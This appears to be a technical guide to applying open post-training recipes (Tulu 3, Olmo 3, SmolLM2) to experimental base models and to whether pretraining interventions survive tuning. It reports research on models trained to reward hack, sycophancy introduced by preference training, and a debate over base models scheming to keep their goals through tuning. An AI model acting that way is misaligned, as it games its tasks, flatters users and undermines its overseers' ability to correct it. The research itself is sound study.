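# Running Open Post-Training Pipelines on Experimental Base Models

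## Background: from base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Post-training, also called tuning, is all the later training, which turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Companies rarely publish their post-training methods, but the Allen Institute for AI has published two complete recipes, Tulu 3 and the Olmo 3 recipe, with data, code and settings. Researchers who experiment on pretraining data can therefore put their own small base models through the same steps and measure how much of the effect of their data changes remains.

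Most of the training time goes into the base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training for its 32-billion-parameter model. Base training included pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens, a short midtraining phase on selected text (heavy in mathematics, code and question answering), and a final phase on very long documents.

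A pretraining intervention is a deliberate change to the pretraining text, made to study its effect on the model. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing about AI systems affects how an AI system behaves. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text and another on the same text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. Models that differ only in such a change are called branches. A difference between these two branches that exceeds the noise is probably due to the added documents.

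To measure the difference, the team gave each base model short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned, and recorded whether the model assigned a higher probability to A or B. This is a reasonable test, but a base model only continues documents. When the text opens with "You are an artificial intelligence", the model predicts what the AI in such a text would do. Tice and colleagues call the range of behaviours the model draws from here its alignment prior. The same network becomes an assistant after training on about two million example conversations and a few hundred thousand comparisons between replies, often with reinforcement learning as well. Any of these stages could erase the prior, leave it unchanged or shift it, and the base-model result doesn't establish which.

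### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example replies, some written by people and many by larger models. Tulu 3 uses about 939,000 of these pairs. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, separates the system's, the user's and the assistant's text. SFT keeps the pretraining objective, raising the log-probability of each token of the reply given the prompt and the reply so far. After SFT, the model answers a question where the base model might have continued with more questions. It also picks up whatever habits the example replies share, including refusals. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model averages 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT and scores lower after every later stage.

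Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs: one prompt, two replies, and a label for the better one. The label can come from a person or from another language model. For a large part of the Olmo 3 pairs nobody judges the replies at all. The preferred one comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the other from a model about a fiftieth of that size, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The loss, which training makes as small as possible, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

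$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h(y_w) - \log h(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the other one; $D$ is the whole set of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$.
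- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The fraction $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the reply $y$ has become since the start of the stage. The loss falls when $h(y)$ rises for the preferred reply relative to the other. If the preferred reply is now twice as likely as under the reference and the other is half as likely, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss for that pair has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.626. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues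 found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

The formula comes from an older method, which first fits a separate reward model to human preferences and then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. The optimal solution is the reference with each reply's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives $\beta$ times the log of the fraction above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so no separate reward model is needed.

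Each branch has its own reference in DPO, and the model and its reference are identical at the first step. Every fraction therefore equals 1 and every pair has a loss of 0.693 in every branch, however strongly a branch already favours one of the replies. DPO trains each branch to shift from its own starting point, whereas SFT trains all of them on the same target text. Based on the mathematics alone, SFT should pull branches together more than DPO does, although real runs are far too short to reach the ideal solution of either.

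In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, from 12.4% to 33.5%, but the safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2. A drop like this from one stage to the next is called erosion. DPO can also introduce unintended habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through the next stage.

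That last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It trains on prompts that have a known answer or a rule that a program can check, and it needs no example replies. Tulu 3 uses roughly 30,000 prompts, ranging from mathematics problems to instructions such as writing a fixed number of paragraphs. The model writes its own answers, and the program gives a reward (10 in Tulu 3) for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. The gains are narrower than those from DPO. Lambert and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its safety average fell again, to 85.5. The reward does not measure safety, so the fall is a side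 effect.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one way to run this stage. The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes every token of an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative, within a limit on the size of each step. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the prompt gives no training signal. GRPO doesn't need the second network that PPO, the older algorithm used in Tulu 3, requires to estimate how well an answer is going.

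Recipes differ in whether and how they use a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. The original GRPO includes the penalty in the loss with a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the latest model, so the penalty limits how far the model moves between updates but not over the whole run. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Since a fixed reference ties each branch to its own starting point, a recipe with a strong penalty probably preserves more of a pretraining difference than one without.

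### What can happen to a pretraining difference

After tuning, the gap between two branches' scores on a test may stay about the same, shrink, or disappear entirely or almost entirely. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the documents about well-behaved AI made a difference of 36 percentage points before tuning and 29 after it, under a plain "AI assistant" prompt. Most of the differences in personality scores between the same models disappeared or nearly did.

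A difference between base models may also reverse after tuning, so testing only the base models can give the wrong sign for the assistant. Another branch, trained with added documents about AI systems that misbehave, chose the misaligned action more often than the control before tuning (51% against 45%) but less often after it (27% against 41%).

The remaining possibility is that a difference between base models stays hidden until further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split a partly trained one-billion-parameter model into six branches and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical SFT, the branches scored within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO stage then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the branch that had ended on web text and by 24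 points in the branch that had ended on safety text. Masking is the general term for cases where a tuned model does not show a difference that is still present in its weights. A single round of tests cannot distinguish a masked difference from one that has disappeared.

### The disagreement over how much pretraining matters

Alex Turner's 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* described a concern that motivates much of this work. If the training text contains predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals, a model trained on it may become more likely to adopt such goals. Whether that matters for a finished assistant depends on how much of pretraining's effect remains after the later training stages, and opinions differ on this.

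Tice and colleagues argue that pretraining sets lasting tendencies. They attribute this to out-of-context learning, in which a model applies statements from its training text in quite different settings, including one where it is itself the AI in question. They expect these tendencies to last because pretraining accounts for most of the computation and data used to train a modern model. They also cite Ji and colleagues (2025) on alignment elasticity, the tendency of language models to resist further training and revert towards what they learned in pretraining. The effects in Tice and colleagues' own experiment shrank after tuning but did not disappear, which fits this view.

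However, the team's direct evidence that tuned models slip back toward their base models' behavior did not hold up. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that a little extra training on multiple-choice and Python questions returned some tuned models to their base-model rates of misalignment. The team did not find this effect when it used about a hundred times as much data, and it now writes in a footnote that it had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The evidence for elasticity therefore comes from other researchers' work.

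AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes the opposing view, calling pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It responds to readers who feared that the group's own scenario about misaligned AI might help cause misalignment. The reply cites Claude 4, Anthropic's assistant, which mostly behaves like the helpful character it was tuned to be and nothing like the robots of science fiction. Claude 4 even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most internet text does not. The reply suggests that Claude 4's faults, such as sycophancy, come from what post-training rewarded.

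This is good evidence that tuning can outweigh the average of the pretraining text. It is weaker evidence about pretraining interventions, because there is no second Claude with different pretraining and the same tuning to compare with the first. Tuning could set the general level of a behaviour and still leave a noticeable difference between two models with different pretraining.

AI Futures Project also discusses a more relevant experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on invented documents that described it as a habitual reward hacker, a model that games its tests instead of doing the task. It then cheated more than a version trained on documents that described the opposite. But every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour rather than just formatting cut the cheating sharply, though according to a footnote, a slight unexplained remainder persisted in one condition.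 AI Futures Project adds that the researchers used fine-tuning to introduce the documents, which it thinks has a stronger effect than scattering the same text through pretraining.

Both sides argue from the share of computation that each stage of training uses. AI Futures Project expected reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to grow from 1–10% of the total to half of it by 2026, and thought this training would instil goals such as success and power. It admits that it knows of no formal argument that a stage's share of computation equals its share of influence on a model's values. The same caution applies to the argument from pretraining's larger share.

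In the comments, a reader asked whether a misaligned base model might scheme to keep its goals through tuning. AI Futures Project replied that a model will learn to act as an agent during reinforcement learning, and that this will "mostly supersede" the effects of pretraining. Another reader objected that in situations far from anything in post-training, a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining data. Ordinary tests would miss that kind of difference.

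The two camps disagree most about reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues ran SFT and DPO but left RLVR for later work, so their experiment provides no evidence about that stage.

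## Deciding whether the base models need tuning at all

Tuning every branch adds a lot to the cost of an experiment, and some claims don't need it. Researchers can use base models alone to test claims about what a corpus teaches, such as whether a model has learned a set of facts, whether one web corpus gives better science scores than another, or whether documents about AI change what the model predicts an AI would do. Claims about how an assistant will behave do need tuning, because tuning turns the base model into the assistant. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, base-model scores alone would have given the wrong sign for one branch.

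Researchers could still skip the tuning if base-model scores reliably predicted tuned-model scores. Several teams have checked this, almost always with tests of ability rather than of behaviour such as refusing or flattering. How well the scores predict depends on the test and on how much the models differ.

### Where base-model scores mislead

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better, and it is the usual way to monitor pretraining. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether it also identifies the model that will be better after fine-tuning. They continued the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, then fine-tuned each version on three kinds of question: commonsense, closed-book, and questions that come with a retrieved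 document. Across the 1,225 possible pairs of versions, the one with lower perplexity was better after fine-tuning in 33%, 35% and 38% of pairs respectively, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The below-chance result probably comes from how the team varied the models. Thirty-five of the 50 saw the same text and differed only in learning rate and training objective. Some learned to fill in deleted spans instead of predicting the next token, which makes a model worse at next-token prediction but apparently easier to fine-tune. One of these had a perplexity of about 3.3 and scored 75.3 on commonsense after tuning, while an ordinary next-token model had a perplexity of about 2.5 and scored 69.8. Only the other 15 varied the text or its labelling. The study is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare training objectives, but weaker evidence about using it to compare branches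 with the same objective.

Zeng and colleagues did better with a few-shot test, in which the base model sees five solved questions with retrieved documents and then answers a new one. The test correctly predicted which model would be better after tuning in 70–77% of pairs. But its accuracy was close to chance for the 20% of pairs whose tuned scores were most alike, and about 90% for the 20% that differed most. Branches that differ in a small share of their training text will often score similarly on tests of general ability, and the prediction fails for such close pairs.

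In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to a pretraining intervention. They trained models of 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material, and gave all of them the same SFT on the Tulu 2 data. For each of 20 multiple-choice tests, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before SFT and the nine scores after it. A correlation of 1 means the tuned scores follow the base-model scores exactly, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

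| Test | What it asks | 240M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical problems | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| WinoGrande | What does a pronoun refer to? | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| MultiRC | Questions on a paragraph | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense twice? | −0.07 | −0.43 |
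| Mean of all 20 | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

With only nine mixtures, a correlation below about 0.67 does not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and 11 of the 20 tests fall below that threshold in the larger model. Some of the low correlations are probably due to noise. WiC has 638 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about two points, which may exceed any real difference between mixtures. Sampling error is a less likely explanation for MultiRC, which has 4,848 questions. Whatever the cause, a base model's lead on such a test does not help predict how the tuned models will compare.

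Fan and colleagues also found that the average probability a model gave to its chosen answer carried over less well in the larger model (a mean correlation of 0.41, against 0.66 in the smaller one), so measures based on probabilities may be worse predictors than measures based on right answers. Before tuning, replacing general web text with text filtered for educational value raised accuracy on sentence-inference tests by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at one billion. Both differences shrank after SFT but kept their signs, so tuning the smaller models would still have given the wrong answer about the larger ones.

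Multiple-choice tests seem even weaker at predicting the quality of open-ended writing, which is most of what an assistant produces. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 16 public base models, from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The base models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the tuned models' scores on HealthBench, which grades medical advice against detailed criteria.

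Li and colleagues also found a much better predictor of tuned performance. They had a strong model write two replies of similar length to each prompt, one that met every criterion and one that broke a chosen few, for example by recommending the wrong drug for a cardiac arrest. The base model then had to pick the better reply. Scores on this task correlated above 0.9 with tuned performance in medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. The team also trained three of the models with reinforcement learning on HealthBench for 200 steps. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtook the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as expected from their base-model scores.

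This probably would not work for branches. The 16 models come from different families and differ up to 250-fold in size, so almost any measure that rises with general quality would correlate well. The weakest models also did no better than guessing. When choosing between two replies with the most obvious flaws, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model 45%. The test is therefore unlikely to separate two one-billion-parameter branches. The team describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for good tuned performance.

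### Where a base-model lead lasted

In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) found that a pretraining advantage persisted through long instruction tuning. DAiSy selects pretraining documents during the run. It uses a small linear model to estimate how much each candidate document would lower the loss on a target set, then trains the language model only on the top-ranked ones. The "window" is the number of candidate tokens per token used, so a window of 16 means fairly strict selection.

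The tuning test used models of 720 million parameters, each pretrained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. The selected branches used documents chosen to favor high-quality educational pages, and the control used documents drawn at random. Fan and Jaggi tuned the models on the Tulu 3 SFT data for one to five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they copied the model and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero, so that they compared only properly finished models. They measured average accuracy on seven reasoning tests, once with plain prompts and once in the chat format used for tuning.

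In chat format, every selected branch led the control after every epoch, by 2.0 to 4.8 points. With a window of 16, the lead on plain prompts fell from 5.0 points before tuning to 3.9 points after five epochs. The lead in chat format was then 3.7 points.

This conflicts with the correlations above less than it may seem to, because much of the seven-test average comes from HellaSwag, PIQA and the ARC science questions, on which base-model scores carried over well in *The Magic Correlations*. The intervention was also large, affecting the choice of nearly every document. A milder one, with a window of 4, gave a less stable result. Its best tuned copy led the control's best by 3.0 points in chat format but only 0.6 points with plain prompts. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, were similar in all the models. Tuning teaches that skill directly, and the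 choice of pretraining text seems to have made little difference to it.

Fan and Jaggi stopped at SFT. Their result is a good reason to expect a clear lead in reasoning to last through that stage, but it gives no information about DPO, reinforcement learning or safety behaviour.

### Why longer pretraining can make a model harder to tune

Longer pretraining on the same corpus can also produce a better base model that becomes a worse assistant after tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls this catastrophic overtraining. The researchers took copies of the one-billion-parameter OLMo model saved at different points in pretraining and tuned them on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a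 test of chat replies, and about 2% worse on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token copy. It performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each copy and averaged three tuning runs. They did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues' explanation is that a model becomes more sensitive to any change in its weights as pretraining continues. To test this, they trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, but eventually the damage grew faster. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

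A simplified two-layer linear network shows why there is a turning point. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. If $\tilde{L}_n$ is the expected pretraining loss after adding noise to a network that has learned $n$ features, then

$$\tilde{L}_n - \tilde{L}_{n-1} \;\ge\; 2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the newest feature, $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, further pretraining makes the network with noise added perform worse.

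Later work attributed the problem to the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. The learning rate normally falls at the end of pretraining, so a late checkpoint differs from an early one in both learning rate and tokens seen. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how much a model's predictions change when a little noise is added to its weights. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining, this sensitivity stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the loss of general ability during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. The team acknowledges that this evidence is correlational.

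The learning rate also affects how much tuning damages a model's general ability. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models and found that, at the same SFT loss, a higher learning rate had done more damage. A larger step changes the model's internal representations roughly in proportion to its size but reduces the loss less than proportionally, so reaching the same loss with larger steps changes the representations more. They recommend the smallest learning rate that does not hurt performance on the tuning task.

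Two other experiments support the view that token count only partly explains how a base model responds to tuning. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) reduced the damage in OLMo-1B by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the tuning loss, or by mixing pretraining text into the tuning data. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained nine models with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay, which keeps weights small. At every pretraining learning rate, models with higher weight decay performed better after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterward.

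Branches in a pretraining intervention should therefore share their token count, learning-rate schedule and weight decay. Otherwise, a difference between the tuned models may mostly reflect how easily each branch can be tuned, rather than the effect of its pretraining text.

### When to tune none, a few or all

These results suggest a rule based on the claim, the test and the size of the difference:

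- Tune none of the branches if the claim stops at the base model, for example that a corpus teaches certain facts or changes the alignment prior. Prompting a base model to play an assistant does not change this, because the result still describes the base model.
- Tune a few if the claim is about the abilities of tuned models, the base-model difference is several points, and the test is one that carries over well, such as HellaSwag or ARC-Easy. The control and the branches at the top and bottom of the ranking are a sensible choice. If their order changes, tune the rest.
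- Tune every branch if the claim is about an assistant's behaviour, if the branches score close together, if their exact ranking is the result, or if they differ in pretraining length or schedule. This includes claims that an intervention has no effect on the assistant, since equal base-model scores don't rule out a difference that appears during tuning.

If there are too many candidates to tune, few-shot tests can shorten the list. In one part of their study, Zeng and colleagues combined several base-model measures to rank 20 models, and the model that performed best after tuning was among the top seven or eight. But they had trained the program that combined the measures on results from 30 other models they had already tuned.

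## Choosing an open recipe

A group that wants to tune every branch the same way needs a recipe whose data, code and settings are all public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Tulu 3 in November 2024 and the Olmo 3 recipe, its current one as of December 2026, in November 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, published a lighter recipe with SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

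### Tulu 3

Ai2 develops its recipes in a shared codebase called open-instruct. The history in its *Welcome to Open Instruct* starts in June 2023. The first Tulu models were LLaMA models fine-tuned on a mix of public instruction datasets. Tulu 2, released in November 2023, used Llama 2 and added DPO, and the Tulu 2.5 project compared DPO with PPO in mid-2024. Tulu 3 added RLVR and a large amount of new synthetic data. Training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on the Tulu 3 SFT data gave an average score of about 60, compared with about 48 for the Tulu 2 data. In February 2025, Ai2 released Tulu 3.1, which replaces PPO with GRPO and does better than Tulu 3 on almost all of Ai2's tests.

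Lambert and colleagues released the SFT, preference and RLVR datasets, the training and evaluation code, and the model checkpoint from each stage. Before training its branches, a group can check its setup by rerunning SFT on the same base model and using its own evaluation code to compare the result with the published SFT checkpoint.

The 939,344 SFT examples fall into seven categories:

| Category | Examples | Share | Main contents |
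|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,000 | 35.6% | Synthetic word problems, competition problems |
| Code | 142,000 | 15.1% | Mostly Python and general programming tasks |
| General chat | 117,000 | 12.4% | Real user conversations from WildChat, human-written replies |
| Safety and non-compliance | 111,000 | 11.8% | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless look-alikes |
| Knowledge | 105,000 | 11.2% | FLAN question answering, scientific papers, tables |
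| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya, a multilingual instruction set |
| Precise instructions | 30,000 | 3.2% | Requests with checkable constraints |

The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model contains about 270,000 pairs. For each prompt, several models generated replies, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Each pair consists of the highest-rated reply, marked as preferred, and a lower-rated one. Some replies were on-policy, meaning they came from the Tulu 3 SFT model, which was then trained on these pairs.

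The on-policy part of the recipe doesn't transfer to an experimental branch, because other models generated all the released pairs. Generating new pairs from each branch would make the data on-policy again, but the branches would then train on different data, and a difference between the tuned models could come from the pairs. Using the released pairs for every branch makes for a cleaner comparison, even though it departs from what Ai2 did.

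None of the 29,946 RLVR prompts concern safety. Half are math problems from GSM8K and MATH, and half are instructions with checkable constraints.

The evaluation suite has a development half, which the team used to choose data and settings, and an unseen half, which it kept aside. MMLU is in the development half, and the harder knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA are in the unseen half. Because the team chose the recipe to raise the development scores, tuned branches may score closer together on those tests than on others, so an experimenter should report both halves.

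Lambert and colleagues also removed training data that overlapped with the tests. They counted a test question as matched if eight-token runs shared with a single training example covered more than half of the question's tokens. If more than 2% of a test's questions matched a dataset, they dropped the dataset or removed the matching examples. This protects only Ai2's own tests. A group that writes a new test, such as one for how an AI behaves under threat of shutdown, has to run the same check against both the tuning data and the documents it added in pretraining.

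### Olmo 3 and the Dolci data

The Olmo 3 recipe has three routes from the same base model. The Think route trains the model to write out long reasoning before it answers. The Instruct route trains it to answer directly, with more emphasis on chat and calling outside tools. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Ai2 calls the data for all three routes Dolci.

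Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model on 2.27 million SFT examples, of which 72% are mathematics, science or code. Many of these repeat a prompt with a different reply, up to 16 times. Replies can run to 32,000 tokens, so this recipe is demanding for a small model. The team also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, so an experimental base model trained only on web text would be less prepared for SFT.

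For most questions about assistants, the Instruct route is the more natural choice. It uses about two million SFT conversations and 260,000 preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* divides the pairs into three parts:

- 125,000 come from delta learning, the unjudged pairing of a large model's reply with a small model's. The bet is that the gap (the delta) between two replies teaches more than the quality of either.
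- For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked a winner and a loser from a pool of 23 open models of varying size and ability, with their reasoning mode switched off.
- The last 10,000 are conversations of several turns.

Delta learning is cheap, but it reinforces any difference between the strong model and the weak one, including unwanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that when the researchers trained on each large part of the data alone, the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than the delta-learning pairs. A group that studies sycophancy could therefore run DPO on only the GPT-judged pairs, or on each part separately.

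Ettinger and colleagues built RL-Zero so that researchers could study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, which is hard to do with models whose pretraining text is secret. They removed overlaps between the RL-Zero prompts and their own pretraining and midtraining text, because a model that has already seen the answers can appear to learn from almost any reward. RL-Zero has separate datasets for mathematics, code and following precise instructions, plus a general mix.

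### Settings for the three stages

An outside group has already rerun the Instruct stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of whether a model's training examples can be detected, lists the settings it used for the 7-billion-parameter model. They appear here beside the settings Lambert and colleagues used for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

| Setting | Tulu 3, 8B | Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B, as rerun in *WildTrace* |
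|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SFT epochs | 2 | 2 |
| SFT maximum length | 4,096 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| DPO learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DPO epochs | 1 | 1 |
| DPO batch size | 128 pairs | 32 pairs |
| DPO β | 5 | 5 |
| RL method | PPO | GRPO, 8 answers per prompt |
| RL learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RL length | 100,000 answers | 450 steps |

The SFT learning rates differ 16-fold. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how the codebases form batches, which is a reason not to copy a rate from one recipe to the other. Smaller models need further changes, which the next section covers.

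The β of 5 looks enormous next to the 0.1 in the worked example earlier, but Tulu 3 uses a length-normalized version of DPO. It divides the log of each fraction $h(y)$ by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the reply:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

For two replies of 50 tokens each, a β of 5 here is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1. For two replies of 500 tokens each, it is equivalent to 0.01, so long replies are less constrained by the reference model. Using a β of 5 with the ordinary loss will keep the model far too close to its reference, and DPO will seem to preserve the pretraining difference because it has hardly changed the model.

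Another problem can come from how the code adds up the SFT loss. When a batch is too big for memory, training code splits it into pieces and often averages the loss within each piece. A token in a piece with little text then counts for more than a token in a full one, and the result depends on how many GPUs the group uses. Lambert and colleagues sum the loss over tokens instead. The choice matters if branches run on different hardware.

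Reinforcement learning used the most compute of any stage in Tulu 3. SFT of the 8-billion-parameter model took 6 hours on 32 GPUs, or about 190 GPU-hours, and RLVR took 65 hours on 8 GPUs, or 520 GPU-hours. Developers need more compute than this because they also have to search for good settings. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four SFT learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours before any DPO.

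### SmolLM2, a recipe for small models

Hugging Face's SmolLM2 models have 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Their post-training recipe has two stages, SFT and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The SFT data, SmolTalk, contains about a million conversations, many of them synthetic, and includes sets for rewriting, summarizing and following simple constraints. For the two smaller models, Hugging Face filtered out function calling and the hardest examples, which the models had little capacity to learn. DPO then uses UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs.

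SmolTalk has no dedicated safety set, so a SmolLM2-style assistant gets little direct training on harmful requests. The data can still contain refusals, because larger assistants wrote much of it. The limited safety training helps an experimenter who wants to see what pretraining alone contributed to refusals, but it makes the result a poor guide to how a commercial assistant behaves.

### What is current in December 2026

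Several recent releases are not successors to these recipes, despite their names. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five share one pretraining recipe, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the smallest can improve substantially at mathematics after post-training that takes little compute. However, *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the release, notes that it includes neither the post-trained models nor the post-training code. The suite is a good source of small base models, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints to branch from, but a group has to supply its own post-training recipe. Four-fifths of the layers are recurrent, so the group should also check that its tuning code supports them.

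DR Tulu 2 came out a day later. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that Ai2 trained in simulated search environments to do research tasks, a much narrower aim than building a general assistant. A new Olmo seems to be on the way, since Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls that training framework one of the core systems behind the next generation. For now, Olmo 3 and its December 2025 update, Olmo 3.1, remain Ai2's latest general recipe. According to VentureBeat, Ai2 reused the 7-billion-parameter recipe for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model.

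The newest fully open effort comes from outside Ai2. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, a model from the Marin project with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active at a time. The project tracked over 100 post-trained versions, and the released model descends from a chain of 14 of them, joined by SFT, RLVR, another preference method and weight merging. The paper is an excellent record of how developers work, but it is awkward to use as a recipe for branches. The team chose each step after seeing how that particular model had turned out, and might have chosen different steps for another base model.

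| | Tulu 3 | Olmo 3 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | SFT, DPO, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR; or RL only (RL-Zero) | SFT, DPO |
| SFT examples | 939,000 | 2.27 million (Think); about 2 million (Instruct) | About 1 million |
| Preference pairs | About 270,000 (8B) | 260,000 (Instruct) | About 60,000 |
| Safety share of SFT data | 11.8% | 4.0% (Think, 7B) | No dedicated set |
| Smallest model officially tuned | 8B; 1B with a variant for OLMo 2 | 7B | 135M |
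| Licence | Apache 2.0 for code; ODC-BY for data, with some non-commercial parts | Apache 2.0 for models | Apache 2.0 |

### What an experimenter needs from a recipe

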